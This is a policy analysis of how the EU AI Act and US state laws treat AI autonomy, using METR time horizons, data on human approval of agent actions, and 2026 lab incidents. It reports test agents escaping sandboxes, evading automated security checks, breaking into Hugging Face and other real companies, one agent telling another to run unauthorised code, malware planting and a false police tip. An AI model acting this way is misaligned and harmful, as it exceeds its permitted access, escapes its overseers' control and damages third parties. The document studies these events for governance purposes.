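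The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework. But Gallagher warns that an auditor can only check whether a company meets the standards it set for itself. If a framework doesn't specify how much supervision an agent needs, a company could pass its audit while its agents run unsupervised.

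## What studies measure: the autonomy of models and the supervision people give

The European Commission would need a measure of what a model can do alone before designating it for its autonomy under Annex XIII. A court applying the states' autonomous-conduct clause would need to know what supervision people gave the model at the time. Researchers have gathered evidence on both, but mostly from programming, where agents are already common and software can check much of their work.

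### Tasks measured in human hours

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, developed the "time horizon", a widely cited measure of what a model can do alone. METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and grades each one by how long a person needs to complete it. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, and estimates the times for the other tasks.

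An agent then attempts every task several times, typically eight according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), and each attempt either passes or fails. METR fits a curve to the results, which has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50 percent. For a made-up model with a horizon of eight hours and a *b* of 1, it is 80 percent on a two-hour task and 20 percent on a 32-hour one.

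The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent runs. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't mean that half of all attempts at any given task of that length succeed. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

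Nobody helps the agent during these tests, which makes the horizon a reasonable measure of working alone.

Measured time horizons rose quickly in 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for its successor, released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the second figure literally, because its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The agents could already do nearly all the test tasks. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

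METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. However, most of the human completion times in the new task set are estimates.

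*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Tasks of two minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models, so extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. For a regulator using these figures, this means that a model with twice the horizon of another isn't twice as autonomous in any simple sense.

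The other, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), examined uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

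An error like that shifts all the models the same way, so their order should mostly stay the same. A stable order suits the EU's test, which compares a model with the leading ones. A fixed legal minimum of, say, ten hours would be much harder to defend.

### Work that software can't mark

METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of them useful. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, with a grade that METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There were only a few tasks of this kind, so the results are weak evidence of how fast models are improving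 at them.

OpenAI has counted how often its researchers' agents need human help. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half had needed at least one human intervention.

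The company published newer figures in November, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

| Estimated human time | Completed without human intervention, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

On these numbers, the tasks that OpenAI's agents finished alone half the time in October were probably around two hours long. METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra is a work week, perhaps twenty times as long. The comparison is rough, because researchers choose what to give their agents and may use several models. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign, so the rise since March may not be purely a gain in capability.

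Still, a large gap isn't surprising. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while a researcher's request often depends on earlier conversations. The investor Ramez Naam, whom Faisal cites, found a similar gap using a stricter standard of 80 percent success. He found real-world horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

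How often agents succeed without intervention also depends on the type of work. OpenAI estimated that its agents did so 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent when writing the code that runs a finished model for users. A single "level of autonomy" for the underlying model would hide this difference.

OpenAI's figures are closer than METR's to the everyday meaning of autonomy because they count human help directly. They are also much harder to compare between companies, since another developer's staff would set different tasks and have different ideas about when to step in.

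### The same model with different software

METR always tests a model together with software that supplies tools and runs the agent's loop. It picks the software after trying the model on a small set of practice tasks, and may use its own simple setup or a commercial product such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that in the earlier version of the test, METR used one standard setup for most models but modified it slightly for two from OpenAI. The published horizon therefore measures how a model performs with software chosen to bring out what it can do.

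A security test shows how much the software around a model can change a result. Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic, ran 72 scenarios in which a web page or other content tried to hijack an agent, and repeated each one ten times. All the agents used the same browser tools. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that attacks on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded 19.03 percent of the time when Codex gave it full access and 5.83 percent when Codex automatically reviewed its actions. The test measures how easily an agent can be hijacked rather than how much it can do, but a regulator measuring either would have to account for the software as well as the model.

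Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used data from Claude Code sessions to track how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest stretches, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat. The growth was smooth across model releases, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic suggests that users had come to trust the product and tried harder tasks, and that the product had improved.

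Anthropic concludes that models can already handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, new settings alone could make an existing model act much more independently.

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, proposes scoring the code that runs an agent for its potential impact and for the oversight it provides. An inspector could see from the code whether the agent needs a person's approval to make a payment, without running the agent. This works for a single product, but less well for a model that thousands of customers have built into their own products, which is what the Commission has to assess under Annex XIII.

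The annex's phrase "the tools it has access to" can describe a model only if somebody specifies the tools. It would be sensible to test each model twice, first with the same standard set of tools, such as a browser, a command line and a file system, and then in its provider's own product. The gap between the two scores would show how much of the autonomy comes from the provider's software. It would also help settle the earlier hypothetical dispute, in which a provider argued that its model completed 70 percent of tasks in its product but only 35 percent with a basic setup.

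### Training compute and agents

It is hard to check how closely training compute still tracks agent performance, because the leading American developers generally don't publish how much they used. Some Chinese developers have published enough to calculate their training compute.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in 2025, uses 32 billion of its parameters on each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb for training compute counts only the parameters used on each token, which gives 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13), or about 3 × 10^24 operations. This is 30 percent of the EU threshold. Moonshot then trained the model further to produce Kimi K2 Thinking, which is better at long agentic tasks. Kimi K2 Thinking would exceed the threshold only if the further training used more than twice as much compute as the original run, which is unlikely.

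In November 2025, METR estimated Kimi K2 Thinking's time horizon at about 54 minutes, roughly 40 percent of GPT-5's. If horizons double every four months, that gap is a little over five months of progress. So a model well below the EU threshold was a useful agent and not far behind the leading models.

The example suggests that 10^25 operations isn't a natural boundary between models that can work alone and models that can't. But one model can't establish a trend, and more compute clearly still helps.

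### Approving, interrupting and looking away

For the state laws, the more useful data is about users. Anthropic's February study found that people who were new to Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it act without asking for any approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Over the same period they interrupted it more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.)

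Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving each step and start watching for trouble. This is plausible, but it depends on what kind of trouble they watch for. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stopped Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). None of the five most common reasons refers to a dangerous action. Users who stop an agent for being slow might not notice if it does something dangerous, such as stealing.

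Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on its models. About 73 percent appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Humans were involved in 67 percent of calls for complex work, compared with 87 percent for the simplest work. For a law about catastrophes, the opposite pattern would be better, since one of Anthropic's examples of complex work is finding unknown security flaws autonomously.

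These percentages are less reliable than they look. Claude classified single calls out of context, and Anthropic couldn't see whether a person checked the work later in the customer's own system. Agents that make more calls also count for more in the sample.

Less reassuring figures from August show that Claude Code users approved 97 percent of permission requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that approved certain commands in advance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention.

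The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. They can evidently be demanding when they have something substantial to read and aren't asked too often. But users can also reject a plan for being clumsy, so this doesn't prove that they would spot a harmful one.

On 14 August, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, now reviews each action in place of the user. This may well be safer than manual approval, but it isn't human oversight. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for another way or asks the user. Manual approval returns only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic announced in October that it would extend the automated check to most of its apps.

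Some people also divide their attention among several agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 10 percent of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 25.6 percent of a sample of individual users had delegated at least one task that would take a person over eight hours. The sample was 0.1 percent of individual users who had let OpenAI train on their requests, and a model estimated how long the tasks would take a person.

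### One dangerous command

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who used Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

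Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic's totals also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding human review to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early in the session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

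A long attack gives a supervisor more than one chance to notice it. If a supervisor had an independent 5 percent chance of noticing each of 20 dangerous commands, they would notice at least one about 64 percent of the time. But the chances are probably not independent, because a supervisor who has stopped reading will miss all 20.

There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6 percent figure everywhere. The testers weren't working on their own projects and would lose nothing if they made a mistake, and Anthropic published the result to justify a change to its product. A bank employee who approves six large transfers a day would surely do better.

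Anthropic found a similar pattern in data from real use. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. The comparison is limited because a model graded the harm, only users who share their data were included, and people who chose the automated check may have differed from the rest.

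### What would count as evidence

A designation would be easiest to support with a direct comparison in which a smaller model matched the leading ones on the same tasks with the same tools. METR's time horizon is the closest existing measure. Even if the smaller model did well on it, the provider could argue that the result doesn't show broad capability, because nearly all the tasks involve computers and code. OpenAI's data on unassisted work could make the evidence somewhat more realistic, but it couldn't support a designation by itself, since nobody has equivalent figures for the other models.

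The experiment with 1,053 testers is the most useful finding on whether oversight was "meaningful". It supports the view that approving a long series of requests can amount to very little supervision. The 97 percent approval rate slightly helps a developer, who could point out that a supervisor who approved nearly everything was behaving normally. Neither finding can show what a particular supervisor did. A court would want the logs of the incident, including how many requests the person had handled before the harmful ones.

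The usage data may matter more before an incident than after it. The state definition covers only foreseeable risks. If a developer knows that a quarter of its users' sessions start with the permission checks off, it would struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee an agent acting unsupervised.

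## What the agent incidents of 2026 show about the definitions

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Several of these incidents closely match the states' autonomous-conduct clause, because a model carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But the known damage was far below the harm that defines a catastrophic risk, and California's law probably didn't require a report on any of the incidents. The EU rules have a lower threshold for harm, but lawyers dispute whether they cover a model that a company is still testing.

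### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI gave several models a very difficult hacking test. It reduced their safeguards to see what they could do and tried to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents reached the internet anyway, shared their discoveries on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

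The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. No injuries were reported, and OpenAI's customer data wasn't affected.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to step in. One team noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people leading the response didn't know about the message board. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. Hugging Face detected it, shut it down and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected the two events on 20 July.

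The June decision is OpenAI's best evidence of human oversight, because people with the power to stop the test had looked at what the agents were doing. But that was two weeks before the attack, and the activity they looked at was inside OpenAI's own network. Nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, and the company describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system until another agent told it to go ahead. That approval can't count as oversight under the state laws, which require a human to provide it.

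The break-in was a cyberattack by any reasonable definition, so it fits the autonomous-conduct clause. It also fits the loss-of-control clause, because the models evaded their developer's control. Neither clause made the incident reportable, because the damage was far below the level for a catastrophic risk and a loss of control is reportable only if somebody is hurt or killed. The incident would also not have been reportable under these two categories if an engineer had directed every step of the attack.

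### Whether the models deceived OpenAI

The remaining possibility was the reporting category for deception, which doesn't require harm. It applies only if the model deceived its developer, outside an evaluation designed to elicit deception, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written shortly after the incident, considers whether this category applied.

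They thought deception was arguable, since the models had tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But the models might have used every available means to solve the task without hiding anything. Evidence published in August makes deception more likely. The Next Web reports that independent investigations by METR and Redwood Research found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but put less effort into avoiding humans. The statute protects a developer's "controls or monitoring", which include automated checks. But evading a check doesn't always involve deceiving someone, so OpenAI could still argue that there was no deception.

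The condition on evaluations is easier. California's law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking skill. As Arnold and Llerena point out, OpenAI doesn't seem to have anticipated an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore reads the exclusion too broadly when it describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

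They considered increased catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet, because the financial harm was limited and most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences somewhat. This underrates the incident a little. The condition is about the risk that an incident demonstrates, so small losses don't determine whether it is met, and OpenAI later called the breach a "warning shot" for the world. A reasonable official could have decided from the evidence available by late August that a report was required. California decided that the incident didn't meet the threshold, which is also defensible.

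### Anthropic and Google

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude had compromised real systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic had given the models hacking exercises and told them that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing partner had left them connected.

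In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. According to GovTech, it reached a database with several hundred rows of production data and continued even after identifying the system as real. In another, Claude Mythos 5 put malware on a public download platform for about an hour, and 15 systems downloaded it. The model gained access to one of these systems, which belonged to a security company. Anthropic later found a fourth incident and, as SecurityWeek reports, commissioned METR to investigate independently.

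The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company* (2026) describes these attacks as undetected at the time, and the April incident came to light about three months later. The people who set up the exercises thought they were overseeing a simulation, so they weren't meaningfully overseeing an attack on a real company.

The loss-of-control clause fits these cases less well than it fits OpenAI's. A model that uses a connection someone left open by mistake to attack its assigned target has hardly "evaded" its developer. The runs in which Opus 4.7 had identified the system as real might be an exception, although it was still pursuing the exercise. The incidents show why the states need separate clauses for autonomous conduct and loss of control, since a model can do damage unsupervised while broadly following its instructions.

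These cases also make the question of intent more concrete. A security tester who attacks the wrong company by mistake is less blameworthy than one who realises the mistake and keeps going, and the logs can show which happened. The difference probably wouldn't affect coverage here, because the clause doesn't compare cyberattacks with human crimes, but it would matter if a model had stolen money in the same circumstances.

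Deception seems unlikely from Anthropic's September assessment, which reports that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions and sometimes tried to stop the task. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

Google's case resembles Anthropic's. On 18 September, Google disclosed that during a cybersecurity test, a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies, which it treated as within the test's scope (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Soares doesn't describe how the model was supervised, how Google discovered the intrusions or what damage they caused. If nobody was watching the model's steps, the conduct fits the autonomous-conduct clause. Even then, it would be reportable only if it had caused enormous damage, a loss of control had injured someone, or the model had deceived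 Google.

### A false tip to the police

In an automated test on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page gave none. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out filling in forms.

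The tip ended up in spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 October, almost twelve weeks later. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) also quotes them as saying that such cases involve real victims and grieving families.

The lack of oversight is clear in this incident, but almost nothing else in the state definition fits. A false tip isn't murder, assault, extortion or theft, and using a public form as its owner intended isn't a cyberattack. The model misled the police, not its developer, so the deception category doesn't apply. It also broke no instruction, so it is hard to argue that it evaded control.

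The law might not cover the model. Haiku is Anthropic's smallest line, and Haiku 4.5 may have taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If so, it isn't a frontier model, and a false tip from it would fall outside the definition even if the tip led to a wrongful arrest or a death.

Only California's law was in force during these incidents, but the classification would be the same under New York's and Illinois's.

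| Incident | Meaningful oversight of the conduct? | Cyberattack or listed crime? | Damage threshold reached? | Deception of the developer? | Report required in California? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No | Cyberattack | No | Arguable | No, according to the state |
| Anthropic's hacking exercises | Probably not | Cyberattacks | No | No, on Anthropic's account | Probably not |
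| Google's Gemini | Unclear | Probably a cyberattack | No sign of it | No sign of it | Probably not |
| False tip in Philadelphia | No | Neither | No | No | No |

### What an earlier report could have changed

The strongest criticism of the state laws is that they did not make the unauthorised internet access in late May reportable, although OpenAI knew about it before July. If it had been reportable, California's 15-day deadline would have passed by mid-June, about a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The May activity would have fitted the vetoed SB 1047's category for models that autonomously do what no user requested, although OpenAI could have disputed whether the activity demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

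A report might not have prevented anything. Arnold and Llerena note that the current laws require little more than a date and a short summary, and a state emergency office may not have seen the significance of an event that OpenAI's own staff had underestimated. They propose that developers report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in areas such as hacking, or expose security failures. A developer then wouldn't have to decide first whether its model had deceived anyone, which is often impossible to know before an investigation.

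Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, likewise told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws wouldn't cover these events, and called for broader ones. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong but that the work isn't finished.

In UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), Laseter warns that badly designed rules could discourage companies from reporting voluntarily. OpenAI went public a day after making the connection, sooner than any of the three state laws would have required. But Hugging Face had already announced the breach, so silence would have been risky. In a separate incident, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts, many of them messages to each other. This time no large company was affected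 that could have announced it, and OpenAI confirmed the incident only after outside researchers had found it. OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill with a different remedy. The AI Kill Switch Act would require some developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. That ability would help only if somebody noticed the problem. OpenAI was able to stop its evaluation, and did so once it understood what was happening.

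Other laws may still apply. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, in a case OpenAI calls completely without merit, and the Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither the lawsuit nor the commission's demand depends on a billion dollars in damage.

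### What the EU rules required

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a template for these reports. Companies that signed the Code of Practice have more precise deadlines. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, followed by updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

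The Hugging Face attack would very likely have counted as a serious incident under the EU rules, since a serious cybersecurity breach qualifies even if nobody is hurt. However, the EU's reporting duty may not have covered the model. California's SB 53 clearly covers development and internal use, but it requires far more harm before an incident qualifies.

The wiki takeover is harder to classify. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the Code's deadlines are for security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents doesn't clearly fit either category. OpenAI nevertheless filed an EU report about it. A Commission spokesperson wouldn't say when, so we can't tell whether OpenAI delayed reporting the takeover, which happened in the spring.

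In May, OpenAI's models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI filed no report about the incident. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged this and that the Act required a report. If the Commission's view is that a report was required, it thinks the reporting duty can apply to events during a test.

OpenAI explained the gaps by telling Infosecurity Magazine that the AI community doesn't "yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment that doesn't look like a traditional security incident, and it promised a framework of its own. This explanation fits the wiki case, but it is less convincing for a break-in at another company, which is a traditional security incident whoever carries it out.

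### Whether the Act covers a model under test

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. Küsters, of the think tank cep, concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption likely puts the breach outside the Act's reporting rules. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, made the same argument to Euronews, calling it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it escaped during development.

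The Commission told Soares that providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks across a model's whole life, starting with its large pre-training run. An unnamed Commission official took a narrower position, which Bot Mutiny quotes from Euronews: "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. This resembles how the law treats a virus that leaks from a laboratory, a comparison the Commission has used itself. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, so the effect on the market is easy to show.

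The lifecycle rule makes sense for a model that a company eventually sells, because the company can't assess the model's risks properly if it ignores what happened during development. The rule is a weaker basis for covering a research model that nobody will ever sell. The escape argument has practical appeal but little support in the Act's wording. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that term for planned trials of AI systems outside the laboratory, not for accidental escapes.

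The Commission may have better arguments than either of these. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, also took part in the attack. OpenAI says agents running on it reproduced one of the exploits and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. The Commission could therefore investigate a model already on the market, even though the research model carried out most of the attack.

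If the research model shared its pre-training run with a released model, the Commission could apply its single-model rule and argue that the research model already counted as being on the market. OpenAI says only that the research model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which doesn't establish whether it shared a pre-training run with any released model.

The Commission could instead examine how the company manages risk, rather than the escaped model itself. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument would be easiest to defend if the Commission could tie the failure to a model that was on sale.

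The answers may differ for Anthropic's models, depending on whether each was on the EU market when it was tested. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on the AI Office's powers over models still in testing. He says the question is difficult because the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product reaches the market.

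### The first enforcement steps

The attacks happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. The duties had applied since August 2025, so a provider that should have reported in July may still have been in breach after 2 August. But it could argue that the Commission can't fine it for conduct before that date.

In August, the Commission sent its first requests for information to selected developers only. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said this was because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of the others (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). On 9 October, she told the Act's Scientific Panel that the first requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions included whether models run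 in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026).

Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the attacks. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for more information about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU.

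On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. No authority has found that either company broke the Act, and no court has ruled on the testing exemption.

If the Commission decides to evaluate a model, Article 92 of the Act lets it request access, including to source code. An implementing regulation requires the Commission to specify the technical means and conditions of that access, and sets out how it involves any independent experts it appoints. The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model from the market would achieve less here, because the model involved was a research model that was never on the market, and OpenAI has already quarantined it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators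 could instead restrict internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. Anthropic has voluntarily turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it trusts its monitoring.

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the law is strong enough but needs stronger enforcement. *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026) reports his complaint that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. Benifei told Soares that the AI Office can already obtain access to models, require mitigation and recall dangerous models, but needs political backing, staff and expertise. He also wants clearer rules, backed by fines large enough to deter companies.

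The Commission's claim that it has "everything in place" is premature. The law gives it powers, but it hasn't yet shown that it can use them on a model that was never for sale, and its small safety unit would have to win a dispute with companies that have a lot to lose.

### A handful of self-reported cases

These cases show that current models can carry out real cyberattacks without human direction. They also give a rough idea of how long developers take to notice such incidents. OpenAI took nine days to link its agents to the Hugging Face incident, while Anthropic took about two months to find the false tip and about three months to find its earliest intrusion. A deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident does not limit these delays.

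The agent incidents of 2026 can't show how often such incidents happen. Anthropic had three in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. After a much larger search, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the figure was four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mostly because the pool was larger. Regulators can't use either rate to estimate how likely the next hacking test is to go wrong.

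The company's first review also covered only cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, so it would have missed a model that was allowed to browse the web and used that access to mislead the police.

A company's silence isn't good evidence that it had no incidents. In July, KQED pointed out that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures and that other developers might have had them too. Google disclosed its own two months later. The EU's Scientific Panel has raised the same concern about unreported incidents. A developer that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that doesn't search, so the number of reported incidents is a poor basis for ranking companies.

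All of these incidents also happened in the developers' own tests, and the most serious involved models that had been told to hack something and had fewer safeguards than the versions customers get. They are weak evidence about what happens when a customer leaves an ordinary agent running unsupervised, which is probably where the autonomous-conduct clause matters most. Anthropic's view that its models are unlikely to behave this way in normal use may be right, but incidents from tests can't confirm it.

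Under the state laws, a catastrophic risk has to be foreseeable. Before July, a developer could have argued that an unsupervised model breaking into another company was speculative. That argument would be harder to make in future cases, because it has now happened and OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. A developer could still dispute that a billion-dollar attack was foreseeable.

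## Autonomy as a scope trigger compared with autonomy as an element of harm

The EU can use a model's autonomy to decide whether its strictest rules apply. The three states use the absence of human oversight to define part of the harm that developers must consider. This difference changes little about what developers of the largest models have to do, but it matters much more for a small model that works well on its own.

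### Three models under both designs

Suppose that two companies sell three models in the EU, California, New York and Illinois:

- The *small agent* is the model from the earlier designation example, trained with 4 × 10^24 operations and strong only at long computer tasks. Its developer has $60 million in annual revenue and has never trained a larger model.
- The *answering model* took 3 × 10^26 operations and only answers questions in a chat window. Its developer has $4 billion in annual revenue.
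- The *approval agent* comes from the same large developer and took just as much compute. It has a browser and a command line, but its users must approve each step.

The table assumes that all three state laws have fully taken effect.

| | Small agent | Answering model | Approval agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the EU's systemic-risk rules apply? | Only if the Commission designates the model | Yes, by presumption | Yes, by presumption |
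| What must the developer do in the EU? | Basic duties such as technical documentation and a copyright policy; after designation, the same as for the other models | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from attack | The same as for the answering model |
| When does autonomy matter in the EU? | When the Commission considers designation | In the risk assessment, and perhaps in an argument that the model poses no systemic risk | In the risk assessment, along with the level of human oversight |
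| Do the state laws apply? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What must the developer do in the states? | Nothing | Publish and follow a framework, publish transparency reports, report critical safety incidents, summarise risks from internal use; in Illinois, hire an auditor | The same as for the answering model |
| When does autonomy matter in the states? | Never | Slightly, in the framework | In the framework, and again after an incident |

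The answering model brings more duties than the small agent, even though it can't act by itself. It could still explain to someone how to make a weapon, a risk that both sets of rules cover.

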